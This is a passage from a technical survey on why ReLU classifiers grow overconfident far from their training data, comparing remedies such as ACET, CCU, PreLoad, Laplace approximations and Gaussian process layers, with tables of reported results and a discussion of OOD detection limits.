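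The shortcut also places variance differently from exact inference. It measures distance from the origin or, in the hidden layers, from the average features. If the training data form two clusters on either side of the origin, the input-layer kernel adds almost no variance in the gap between them. If some training examples lie far out in one direction, exact inference with the spline kernel would reduce the variance around them, but the shortcut adds the full prior variance there.

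A different prior can justify confidence far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, one with an RBF kernel and one with a kernel that assumes the function is periodic. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 compared with 0.029), and its uncertainty did not rise outside the range of the data. High uncertainty there would be a mistake for someone who knows that the function repeats.

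## Remedies that change the network or its training

A classifier can become less certain far from its training data without a distribution over its weights. It can be trained to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, or its architecture can be changed so that the gaps between logits don't grow linearly with distance from the data. Some of these remedies give stronger guarantees than a Gaussian over the weights does. Most require retraining, and those that do best on ordinary images also need examples of unfamiliar images.

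### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues followed their theorem with two training methods. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them. It minimises

(average cross-entropy on training images) + λ × (average of log maxₖ pₖ(z) over noise images z),

where pₖ(z) is the probability of class k. The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. They set λ to 1 and filled half of each batch with noise. Half of the noise images start as training images with shuffled pixels and half as uniform noise, and all of them then go through a blur and a contrast stretch.

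For each noise image, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) searches for the change of up to 0.3 per pixel that makes the network most confident, then penalises the confidence on the changed image. The search takes 40 gradient steps per batch, so training is much slower.

The table gives the MMC on fresh noise and then on adversarial noise, which a 200-step search has altered to raise the network's confidence.

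| Training set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.463 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 0.102 | 0.100 / 0.162 |
| SVHN | 0.720 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 0.946 | 0.100 / 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 0.985 | 0.100 / 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 / 1.000 | 0.010 / 0.985 | 0.010 / 0.013 |

Networks trained with either method assign equal confidence to every class on noise. But outside MNIST, CEDA's low confidence disappears after a small change to the image, while ACET's mostly remains. Neither method raised the test error by more than 0.8 percentage points.

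The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so these figures are a favourable case. The benefit varied on photographs. ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's MMC on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but left it at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the familiar ones.

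### Scaling the noise again

CEDA and ACET change the weights but not the architecture, so the trained network is still piecewise affine and the 2019 theorem still applies. All the training noise lies within the valid pixel range, and the penalty does not directly constrain the slopes of the logits in the outer regions.

Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale uniform noise before the ACET networks reached 99.9% confidence.

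| Training set | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the top logit to exceed the other nine by about 9.1 if those nine are equal. On MNIST this lead therefore grew by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of δ on average, so ACET made the network practically flat along a typical noise ray. On CIFAR-100 the median factor did not change, even though the network's confidence on unscaled noise was already as low as possible.

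The MNIST result also depends on the training run. In the 2020 tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, an MNIST network trained with ACET had a confidence of 1.000 on noise multiplied by only 2,000, while an SVHN network trained with ACET had 0.179. This reverses the earlier order of the two datasets, so knowing the training method helps little in predicting how far from the data a network will fail.

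### Comparing two densities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, keep the ReLU network but mix its softmax with a uniform distribution. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits one density p_in(x) to the familiar training images and another, p_out(x), to a large collection of unrelated images. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class y as

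p(y | x) = (p_in(x) sᵧ(x) + λ p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)),

where sᵧ(x) is the network's softmax probability and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. The mixing changes the confidence but not the order of the classes.

The guarantee depends only on the ratio R = p_in(x)/p_out(x). Since sᵧ(x) is at most 1,

p(y | x) ≤ (1/K)(1 + (K − 1)R/λ).

If R goes to zero, every class probability goes to 1/K, however confident the network is. Both p_in and p_out are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, so they go to zero far from the data. R also goes to zero there if p_in shrinks faster than p_out, which happens when every Gaussian in p_out is wider than every Gaussian in p_in. If p_in contained the widest Gaussian, R would grow with distance, and the class probabilities would approach the network's own. Training can change the widths and break the condition, so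 Meinke and Hein reset the widths in p_out at every gradient step to at least twice the largest width in p_in.

In an example with two classes and one input feature, p_in is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and p_out is a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, both centred on zero. If the network is always certain, the mixed confidence is 0.83 at the centre, 0.79 at a distance of 1, 0.53 at 3 and 0.502 at 4. It falls far faster than with the cubic spline correction. The confidence is low at the centre only because there is one feature. With d features, the ratio R = p_in/p_out is 2ᵈ at the centre, which is so large for an image that mixing leaves the confidence there practically unchanged.

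The theorem also gives an explicit distance from the nearest training point beyond which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K. This bound holds in every direction and doesn't require the input to move along a ray from the origin.

A second guarantee covers a whole ball of inputs. To bound R inside the ball, Meinke and Hein subtract the ball's radius from the distance between its centre and each Gaussian in p_in, and add the radius to the distance between its centre and each Gaussian in p_out. For each of 200 uniform noise images per dataset, they found the largest surrounding ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched these balls for inputs on which other methods were more confident than on a typical familiar image.

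The search succeeded for every ball on all five datasets against both outlier exposure and an ensemble of five networks. It succeeded for 72.5% to 100% of the balls against Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the variance across passes, and for at most 3.5% against ACET. The test favours CCU because CCU's guarantee defines the balls, but ACET did nearly as well with no guarantee. The ensemble and dropout results matter more for the Bayesian remedies, because the search found noise on which the averaged networks' predictions agreed.

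On ordinary images, most of CCU's benefit seems to come from its training data. Outlier exposure used the same data, the 80 Million Tiny Images collection (no longer available), and performed similarly. For separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.942 with CCU, 0.953 with outlier exposure and 0.873 with ordinary training. CCU's test error on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, up from 23.3%, although Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy. Their results on the other four datasets are consistent with that claim.

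### An extra class with a quadratic logit

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, achieve a guarantee without modelling any density. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit is

Σ wⱼ hⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ positive,

where the hⱼ(x) are the features in the last hidden layer. The other logits are linear in the same features. In the outer region, the features grow at most linearly with δ, so the ordinary logits grow at most like δ. The extra logit grows like δ² as long as at least one feature keeps growing. The softmax then gives the extra class a probability that tends to 1.

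The theorem assumes that no two features have the same rates of change with respect to the input. ReLU features often break this assumption, because any two that are off in the same region both have rates of zero. But the proof needs only one growing feature, so the conclusion usually still holds. If no feature grows, a weaker theorem still shows that the probability of each original class stays below 1 in the limit.

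The one-dimensional network from earlier has the logit 2x − 1 for positive x. This is equivalent to having two logits, 2x − 1 and 0, and a third, 0.1x² − 5, can be added as an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Class 1 still has a probability of 0.9999 at x = 5 and 0.98 at x = 20, but at x = 25 the extra class has 0.9998. With a coefficient of 0.001, the extra class would take over only at about x = 2,000. The extra class's probability approaches 1 as x grows for any positive coefficient, but the coefficient learned in training has to make this happen at useful distances. Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images.

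With PreLoad, the largest probability still tends to 1 far from the training data, but it belongs to the class that means "unfamiliar". Removing that class and rescaling the remaining probabilities would produce an ordinary overconfident ReLU network again. The method therefore suits systems that can reject an input.

The table gives the FPR@95 in percent, averaged over five training runs. The distant inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000, and the ordinary inputs come from six datasets of images with valid pixel values.

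| Method | CIFAR-10: distant | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-100: distant | CIFAR-100: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| DDU | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 39.5 |

The extra class with a linear logit has an error bar of 20.0 on both averages for distant noise, which one complete failure in five runs would produce. Under the 2019 theorem, such a failure can happen because a linear extra logit need not have the largest slope. On ordinary images, the linear and quadratic versions perform about equally well. Squaring the features therefore fixes the overconfidence on distant inputs, while the gains on nearer inputs come from training on unrelated images.

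DDU, by Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a Gaussian mixture to the hidden features of a trained network and rejects inputs whose features have low density under it. It needs no unfamiliar images and no retraining. It rejected all the distant noise but did far worse than PreLoad on ordinary unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning an existing network with PreLoad for 10 epochs, instead of training a new one for 100, preserved PreLoad's result on distant noise but lost some of its advantage on ordinary unfamiliar images.

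### Radial basis functions

A radial basis function (RBF) network places a Gaussian bump on each training point xₗ and computes its logits as

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Far from all the training points every bump is close to zero, so the logits are too. Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

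Here α is the sum of the absolute differences between two classes' coefficients, maximized over all pairs of classes. The proof uses the fact that each bump is at most exp(−γr²) at distance r or more, so no two logits differ by more than α exp(−γr²). If this bound is smaller than log(1 + Kε), the softmax stays within ε of uniform.

With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.6. Multiplying α by 100 raises the distance only to 3.4, because α appears inside a logarithm. The distance in this theorem is to the nearest training point, not to the origin, so the guarantee also covers sufficiently wide gaps between clusters of data. A Gaussian over the weights of a ReLU network offers no such guarantee in those gaps.

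The theorem shows that a classifier can be equally confident in every class far from its data. But an RBF network on raw pixels compares images by pixel distance, which D'Angelo and Henning suspected reflects similarity between images poorly. In the form the theorem uses, the network also needs one basis function per training example. Later methods therefore apply a similar kernel to learned features.

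### Layer normalisation and periodic units

Layer normalisation cancels the growth of the features along δx, so the logits approach fixed values. A skip connection that bypasses the normalisation can let the logits grow again.

Rashid and colleagues point out that a network with bounded logits cannot become arbitrarily confident, and that batch normalisation doesn't give the same protection. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts one set of constants fixed during training and divides by another, so it is an affine layer and the theorem for ReLU networks still applies.

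Bounded logits can still give very high confidence. Normalising a layer of 512 features gives them a combined length of √512 ≈ 22.6. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can be 22.6 apart, which leaves the less likely class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. If the layers before the normalisation have no offsets, scaling the input doesn't change the normalised features. The network is then exactly as confident at δx as at x, so a training image that it classifies with confidence 0.999 keeps that confidence however much the image is scaled up.

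The 2025 theorem of Ziomek and colleagues has the same limitation. It covers infinitely wide networks whose average output equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. The kernel of this process, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the outputs at two inputs respond to changes in the weights. Without normalisation, the kernel's value at (x, x) grows with the length of x, but a single layer-normalisation layer keeps it below a constant C.

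A standard kernel argument then limits the average output at every input to

max|y| √(nC/λ_min),

where n is the number of training examples, max|y| is the largest label in absolute value and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training data. The paper prints this with max|y| inside the square root and n outside, but doubling every label has to double the average output, so the printed version can't be right in general. With labels of ±1, n = 1,000, C = 10 and λ_min = 0.1, the bound is 316. A logit of that size would mean complete certainty for any practical purpose. The theorem also concerns regression, so its application to classifiers trained with cross-entropy is only suggestive.

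Units with a periodic output are also bounded. In a network with 100 sine units and output weights of at most 0.5 in absolute value, the logit lies between −50 and 50 before the offset is added. As δ grows, the logit at δx may keep moving between positive and negative values, in which case the confidence does not converge.

Meronen, Trapp and Solin proposed periodic units for Bayesian networks in 2021 because of their behaviour at infinite width. If a hidden unit computes √2 cos(w·x + b) with a uniformly random phase b, the average product of its outputs at x and x′ is the average of cos(w·(x − x′)). For Gaussian weights w, this is the RBF kernel, which is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the inputs. The infinitely wide network's confidence therefore becomes uniform far from all the data, as it does for other Gaussian processes with this kernel. A finite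 number of periodic units only approximates the kernel, and a finite network with one trained set of weights has no such guarantee.

### Gaussian process output layers

Deep kernel learning replaces the last layer of a network with a Gaussian process whose inputs are the hidden features. With an RBF kernel and a prior mean of zero, the logits return to their prior distribution as the features move away from those of the training data. Averaging the predictions over the process then gives every class the same probability.

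Kristiadi and colleagues trained such models from the same networks they used for last-layer Laplace and tested them on noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the MMC.

| Training set | Ordinary training | Last-layer Laplace | Deep kernel learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.586 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.565 |
| SVHN | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.486 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.431 |

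Deep kernel learning did much better on MNIST and much worse on the other three datasets. Its predictions were also far from uniform. Sampling doesn't explain this, because each prediction averaged 20 draws, and with ten equally likely classes the leading class would get only about 0.21 by chance. A learned prior mean may have favoured some classes, or the features of the scaled noise may still have resembled those of training images.

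Deep kernel learning was not reliable on ordinary images either. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers, it had an AUROC of 0.631, compared with 0.788 for ordinary training. Kristiadi and colleagues prefer last-layer Laplace for this reason and because, unlike deep kernel learning, it does not require retraining.

SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses the problem of features that stay close to those of the training data even when the input moves far away. It uses spectral normalisation to limit how much the hidden layers can stretch differences between inputs. In a residual block, which computes x + g(x), this also limits how much distances can shrink. If g multiplies any distance by at most c, with c below 1, the block multiplies it by at least 1 − c. With c = 0.5, ten blocks keep at least 1/1024 of the original distance, so inputs that move far enough apart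 must also have distant features. This argument does not cover layers that reduce the number of features, which can still discard differences.

SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, using a large, fixed set of random cosine features. The distribution over their weights comes from a Laplace approximation. Like last-layer Laplace, SNGP is therefore Bayesian in its last layer, but its final features are bounded. With the exact kernel, the class probabilities would become equal in the limit far from the data, but with a finite set of cosines they can still somewhat favor one class there.

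### Combining noise training with a weight posterior

Kristiadi and colleagues added last-layer Laplace to ACET networks, which allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Each cell in the table gives the MMC on adversarial noise within the valid pixel range, then on noise multiplied by 2,000.

| Training set | Ordinary training with Laplace | ACET alone | ACET with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
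| MNIST | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.100 / 1.000 | 0.101 / 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.997 / 0.174 | 0.781 / 1.000 | 0.768 / 0.160 |
| SVHN | 0.976 / 0.275 | 0.104 / 0.179 | 0.108 / 0.150 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 / 0.059 | 0.015 / 0.993 | 0.015 / 0.054 |

On CIFAR-100, both methods are needed, because ACET controls confidence near noise images of ordinary size and Laplace controls it on enormous inputs. On SVHN, ACET alone is nearly sufficient. The search for adversarial noise maximised the confidence of the network with its trained weights, so a search that maximised the confidence of the averaged prediction instead might find inputs where that confidence is higher.

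### Guarantees and requirements

Last-layer Laplace, the cubic spline correction and DDU can be used on a trained ReLU network without retraining it. If retraining is possible and suitable unfamiliar images are available, CCU or PreLoad can give a stronger limit, along with much better detection of ordinary unfamiliar images than standard training gives. In the table, "limit" means the behaviour along δx.

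| Method | Limit guaranteed | Retraining needed | OOD data needed | Bayesian part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Below 1 if the slopes of the logits are uncertain | No | No, but the 2020 tuning uses noise | Gaussian over last-layer weights |
| Cubic spline correction | Uniform | No | Optional, for tuning | Gaussian process added to each logit |
| CEDA and ACET | None | Yes | Yes, noise suffices | None |
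| CCU | Uniform | Yes | Yes | Bayes' rule for familiar and unfamiliar sources, no weight posterior |
| PreLoad | Extra class tends to 1 if a feature grows | Yes, or fine-tuning | Yes | None |
| DDU | Rejection if the features grow | No | No | Density of the features, no weight posterior |
| RBF network | Uniform | Yes | No | None |
| Layer normalisation | Below 1, possibly only just | Only if the network lacks it | No | None |
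| Periodic units | Bounded below 1, may not converge; uniform at infinite width | Yes | No | Weight posterior in the 2021 proposal |
| Deep kernel learning | Uniform with a zero-mean RBF process, if the features move away | Yes | No | Gaussian process over the logits |
| SNGP | Uniform with the exact kernel, if distances survive the hidden layers | Yes | No | Laplace approximation over the output layer |

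## What the limit says about inputs met in practice

The limits derived so far describe confidence at δx as δ grows without bound, but real inputs are always a finite distance away. The limits matter in practice if real inputs move outwards along something like a ray and get far enough for confidence to approach its limit. Dates, laboratory values and sensor readings can move this way, but photographs mostly can't.

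### Bounded and unbounded inputs

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image whose brightest value is 0.8 leaves the valid range when it is scaled by a δ greater than 1.25. Many photographs contain a pixel close to 1, so they leave the range when δ is only slightly above 1. Clipping the scaled values would keep them in range, but the theorem doesn't cover clipped images.

Laboratory values have no such upper bound. Suppose a network was trained on creatinine levels in milligrams per decilitre, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A new hospital reports them in micromoles per litre, which makes every number 88 times as large. A normal level of 1 becomes 88, 290 standard deviations above the mean. If the gap between two logits grows by 0.05 per standard deviation, the change of units adds 14.5 to it. If the other features roughly cancel out, the network's confidence is then 0.9999995.

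Ulmer and Cinà's single-feature result applies to measurements like this one but, as they point out, not to categorical or ordinal features. Blood group, for example, has no values that go to infinity.

A range check that compares each feature with its minimum and maximum in the training data would catch the creatinine error without Bayesian inference. It would miss a patient whose values are all in range but form an unusual combination. Clipping each feature to its training range stops the logits from growing, but it hides the error. The network then predicts as if the patient had the highest creatinine level in the training data, possibly with high confidence.

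### Predictions that drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that on many datasets, networks became less confident as their inputs became less familiar, although the theorem might suggest the opposite. Predictions tended to move towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

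For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this constant is the set of class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each a probability of 0.1, so a network that drifts towards it becomes uncertain. But if 90% of the patients in the training data were healthy, it gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9, and a network that drifts towards it remains fairly confident.

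Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the data. The shifted data included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new users. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

To measure how far a test set had shifted, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The shift score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct source. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the constant. This distance generally fell as the score rose, both in classification and in two kinds of regression. In one kind, the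 network predicts a mean and a variance, and the predicted variance grew with the shift, which would not happen if the outputs merely shrank towards zero.

Most of the shifted images and texts in these tests still belonged to the original classes, so the results provide little evidence about new classes. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could move the average prediction towards the constant.

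The drift also failed to appear in some tests of a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding random black and white specks moved them away from it. The predicted ages rose as the specks increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### Why the features shrink

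The weight matrices of a trained network multiply a few directions by large numbers, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of a shifted input lie partly along other directions, which the next matrix multiplies by small numbers.

For example, a matrix might multiply vectors along one direction by 5 and vectors perpendicular to it by 0.1. A feature vector of length 1 then grows to length 5 if it lies along the first direction, but only to about 2.5 if it lies at 60 degrees to it. If three layers each halve the features relative to their usual size in this way, the features end up at an eighth of that size, and the offsets largely determine the output.

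Kang and colleagues observed each part of this process in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the MNIST digits or added noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the directions the weights favoured, and the later layers' features shrank. When they set a late layer's features to zero, the remaining offsets gave a prediction close to the optimal constant. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

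They also offer a partial explanation of why training produces such matrices. In deep, wide ReLU networks without offsets in their hidden layers, idealised gradient descent tends to produce weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the average size of the output when the features at some layer have only a small component along that direction. One part of the bound shrinks with that component, and another depends on the network's depth and remains even if the component is zero. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but the theorem does not prove it.

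### How both results can hold

Kang and colleagues changed the content of inputs while keeping their size roughly the same, whereas the theorem is about scaling up a single input. A network can therefore be uncertain about an unfamiliar image but become certain when the image's pixel values are multiplied by 20.

Suppose a two-class network's only offset is 0.2, in its last layer. Its logit at δx is exactly δg(x) + 0.2, where g(x) is the part that depends on the input. For a familiar image, g(x) might be 8, which gives a confidence of 0.9997. For an unfamiliar image, the features are smaller and g(x) might be 0.5, so the logit is 0.7 and the confidence is 0.67. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 20 raises its logit to 10.2 and its confidence to 0.99996. With smaller features, the image has to be scaled up further to reach a given confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 as δ grows unless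 g(x) is exactly zero.

The theory of Kang and colleagues is consistent with this, because it covers only inputs of length 1 or less. The drift is the more useful result for images, whose pixel values are bounded, while the theorem is more useful for features that can grow.

Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards the constant will abstain. On four image datasets, this network abstained more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier never did.

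This strategy would not be reliable for inputs that grow along a ray. The predicted rewards of a ReLU network also become linear in δ, so when δ is large enough, the network chooses the action whose predicted reward has the largest slope, and nothing ensures that this action is to abstain.

### Forecasting dementia years ahead

The networks in Hoffmann and Klein's Alzheimer's study predict whether a patient is cognitively normal, is mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease. One of their inputs, the date of the brain scan, grows as time passes.

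The training set contained 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008. Another 257 observations from the same years formed a familiar test set. The later tests used scans from 2016 to 2022 or from 2023 to 2025, all of people who had joined in that first period. A pretrained network and a smaller convolutional one reduced each scan to 64 numbers.

Hoffmann and Klein propose a meta-learner, a network that adapts to each patient without retraining. Its context encoder turns each of the patient's earlier scans, together with its diagnosis, into a complete last-layer weight matrix. The model averages these matrices and uses the result to classify the features of the new scan.

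This personal last layer is still a single weight matrix, so the theorem applies. The Bayesian version adds a last-layer Laplace approximation for each patient, based on that patient's earlier visits, and averages the softmax over random draws. It takes one or two seconds per patient on a laptop processor.

The table gives the results for the 92 observations from 2016 to 2022. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is averaged over the three classes. Log loss is the average cross-entropy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, summed over the classes. Lower values are better for everything except F1.

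| Model | F1 | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.0% | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary network with Laplace | 5.9% | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Meta-learner | 27.1% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Meta-learner with Laplace | 27.1% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the patient's history, which cuts the ordinary network's calibration error from 0.52 to 0.22. The Laplace approximation then lowers it to 0.18 without changing the log loss or the Brier score. The approximation helps more when the history is left out, but the predictions are still slightly worse than giving each class a probability of one third, which would have a log loss of 1.10 and a Brier score of 0.67.

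The calibration gain on the meta-learner is also uncertain. The calibration error is computed over 15 bins, with about six observations per bin on average. For 2023 to 2025 the error fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but on only 11 observations. Hoffmann and Klein also chose the prior variance partly with data from outside the training period, which would tend to favour the Bayesian version in these tests.

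The averages in the table cast doubt on Hoffmann and Klein's claim that confidence reaches its limit within a few years. An F1 score of 6.0% over three classes means accuracy is at most 18%. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the ordinary network's mean confidence was at most about 0.70.

A simulation with ten disease stages leads to the same conclusion. The meta-learner trained on just over a year of data, and the tests reached about four and a half years beyond it. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and the calibration error was 0.64 without the Laplace approximation and 0.39 with it. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so it was at most 0.78 without the approximation and 0.53 with it. The network without the approximation was badly overconfident, but its average confidence was still some way below 1.

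The paper's abstract describes the Bayesian meta-learner as "guaranteed to be less overconfident" in long-term predictions. The paper proves that the deterministic version becomes overconfident, but its evidence that the Bayesian version improves on this is experimental. The exact limit derived earlier supports part of the claim, since averaging over weights normally keeps the limiting confidence below one.

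### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The theorem implies that an attacker can get almost any input past an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence threshold by multiplying it by a large enough number, provided the classifier doesn't limit the size of its inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights. Scaling doesn't let the attacker choose the class, which depends on the input's direction, but they can try several directions.

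Averaging over a Gaussian makes it harder to find a distant input that gets high confidence, but still possible, because the limit varies with direction. In the earlier example of a last layer with two weights and a prior variance of 100, confidence levelled off at 0.579 along one ray and at 0.99997 along another. A low average over random directions therefore doesn't protect against someone who searches for a direction with a high limit.

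A guarantee of uniform confidence at infinity has a different gap, because an attacker can choose an input at a finite distance, where confidence may still be high. In the running example with the added cubic variance, confidence peaked at 0.95 around δ = 8 before falling. Rejecting inputs outside the valid range removes this option, and it works for any classifier.

For images in the valid range, an attacker has to search for content that produces high confidence. Low average confidence on noise is weak evidence that such a search will fail. If 999 noise images have a confidence of 0.1 and one has 0.99, the mean is 0.101, but the attacker only needs to find the image with 0.99. Last-layer Laplace, for instance, left confidence close to 1 on adversarial noise of ordinary size.

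A search can also reverse the drift of predictions towards a constant. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. The altered digits were further from the training data by the paper's shift score, yet the predictions moved away from the constant and the features grew at every layer. They suggest that the search aligns the features with the directions the weights respond to. The tendency of features to shrink therefore applies to inputs that nobody has selected for high confidence.

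### Unfamiliar images of ordinary size

In OOD benchmarks, "near" and "far" refer to similarity of content. For a network trained on cats, a photograph of a dog is near and a photograph of woven cloth is far. Both photographs have ordinary pixel values, so good results on far-OOD images do not test the limit.

A guarantee about the limit doesn't imply anything about these images either. Any classifier can be modified to have uniform confidence in the limit along every ray without changing its score on any image benchmark. The modified classifier keeps the original probabilities inside a ball that contains every valid image, and outside the ball it mixes them with a uniform distribution whose share grows to one with distance.

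Tests of actual methods also show that rejecting inputs far from the training data does not ensure good detection of ordinary unfamiliar ones. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, DDU rejected all the noise of enormous magnitude, but on ordinary unfamiliar images it did far worse than an extra class with a linear logit, which has no guarantee far from the training data.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no refinement of these methods will make them reliable. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its own classes, so its confidence measures how clearly one of those classes fits better than the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

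A network's prediction can be uncertain for a familiar input, and an unfamiliar input can have features close to those of the training data. Some ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects and have more than one valid label, so predictions for them are rightly uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and a score based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537.

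Across 14 ImageNet models, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, scores based on the logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. This is poor, but clearly better than random scores, which would accept 95%. Kang and colleagues' results help explain why confidence gives some indication of whether an image is familiar, and the overlap between dogs and cats shows how it can fail.

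Li and colleagues estimated how much error would remain even with the best possible score by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using their features. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images, the error on the hardest dataset was more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, but a linear classifier can't establish that, because a curved boundary might separate the same features better.

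Li and colleagues also criticize Bayesian methods. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to three ImageNet classes with increasing amounts of training data. As the data grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the MAP network's performance. They conclude that weight uncertainty must measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar, because unlimited data would eliminate this uncertainty while unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

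The experiment agrees with the earlier calculation, which showed that more data can raise the limiting confidence. However, the argument about unlimited data does not hold for neural networks in general, because data narrow the posterior only in the directions they constrain. Uncertainty therefore remains for any unfamiliar input that activates a feature that is zero on all training inputs. A dog whose features match those of a cat does not activate such a feature, and no choice of posterior over the last layer makes it detectable.

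Giving the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs trains it to judge whether an input is unfamiliar, but the result depends on the examples used for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that detectors trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar data tend to perform better than the alternatives but need complete and relevant training data.

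Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give low confidence on unrelated images. In a test by Li and colleagues, it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of familiar classes, a drop that OOD benchmarks don't measure. For a user who wants the classifier to cope with blurred photographs, this drop may matter more than better detection of unrelated images.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) presents a related problem as complementary to this argument. A detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly classed them as familiar. After retraining without the memos, the AUROC was 0.911.

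Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets for signs of the same mistake. The test flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. The mistake therefore doesn't explain the weak results on common benchmarks. In 19 correctly constructed settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the features often contain information that detectors can't extract without prior information about the unfamiliar data. Balachandran's paper is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher.

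### Do transformers fall under the theorem?

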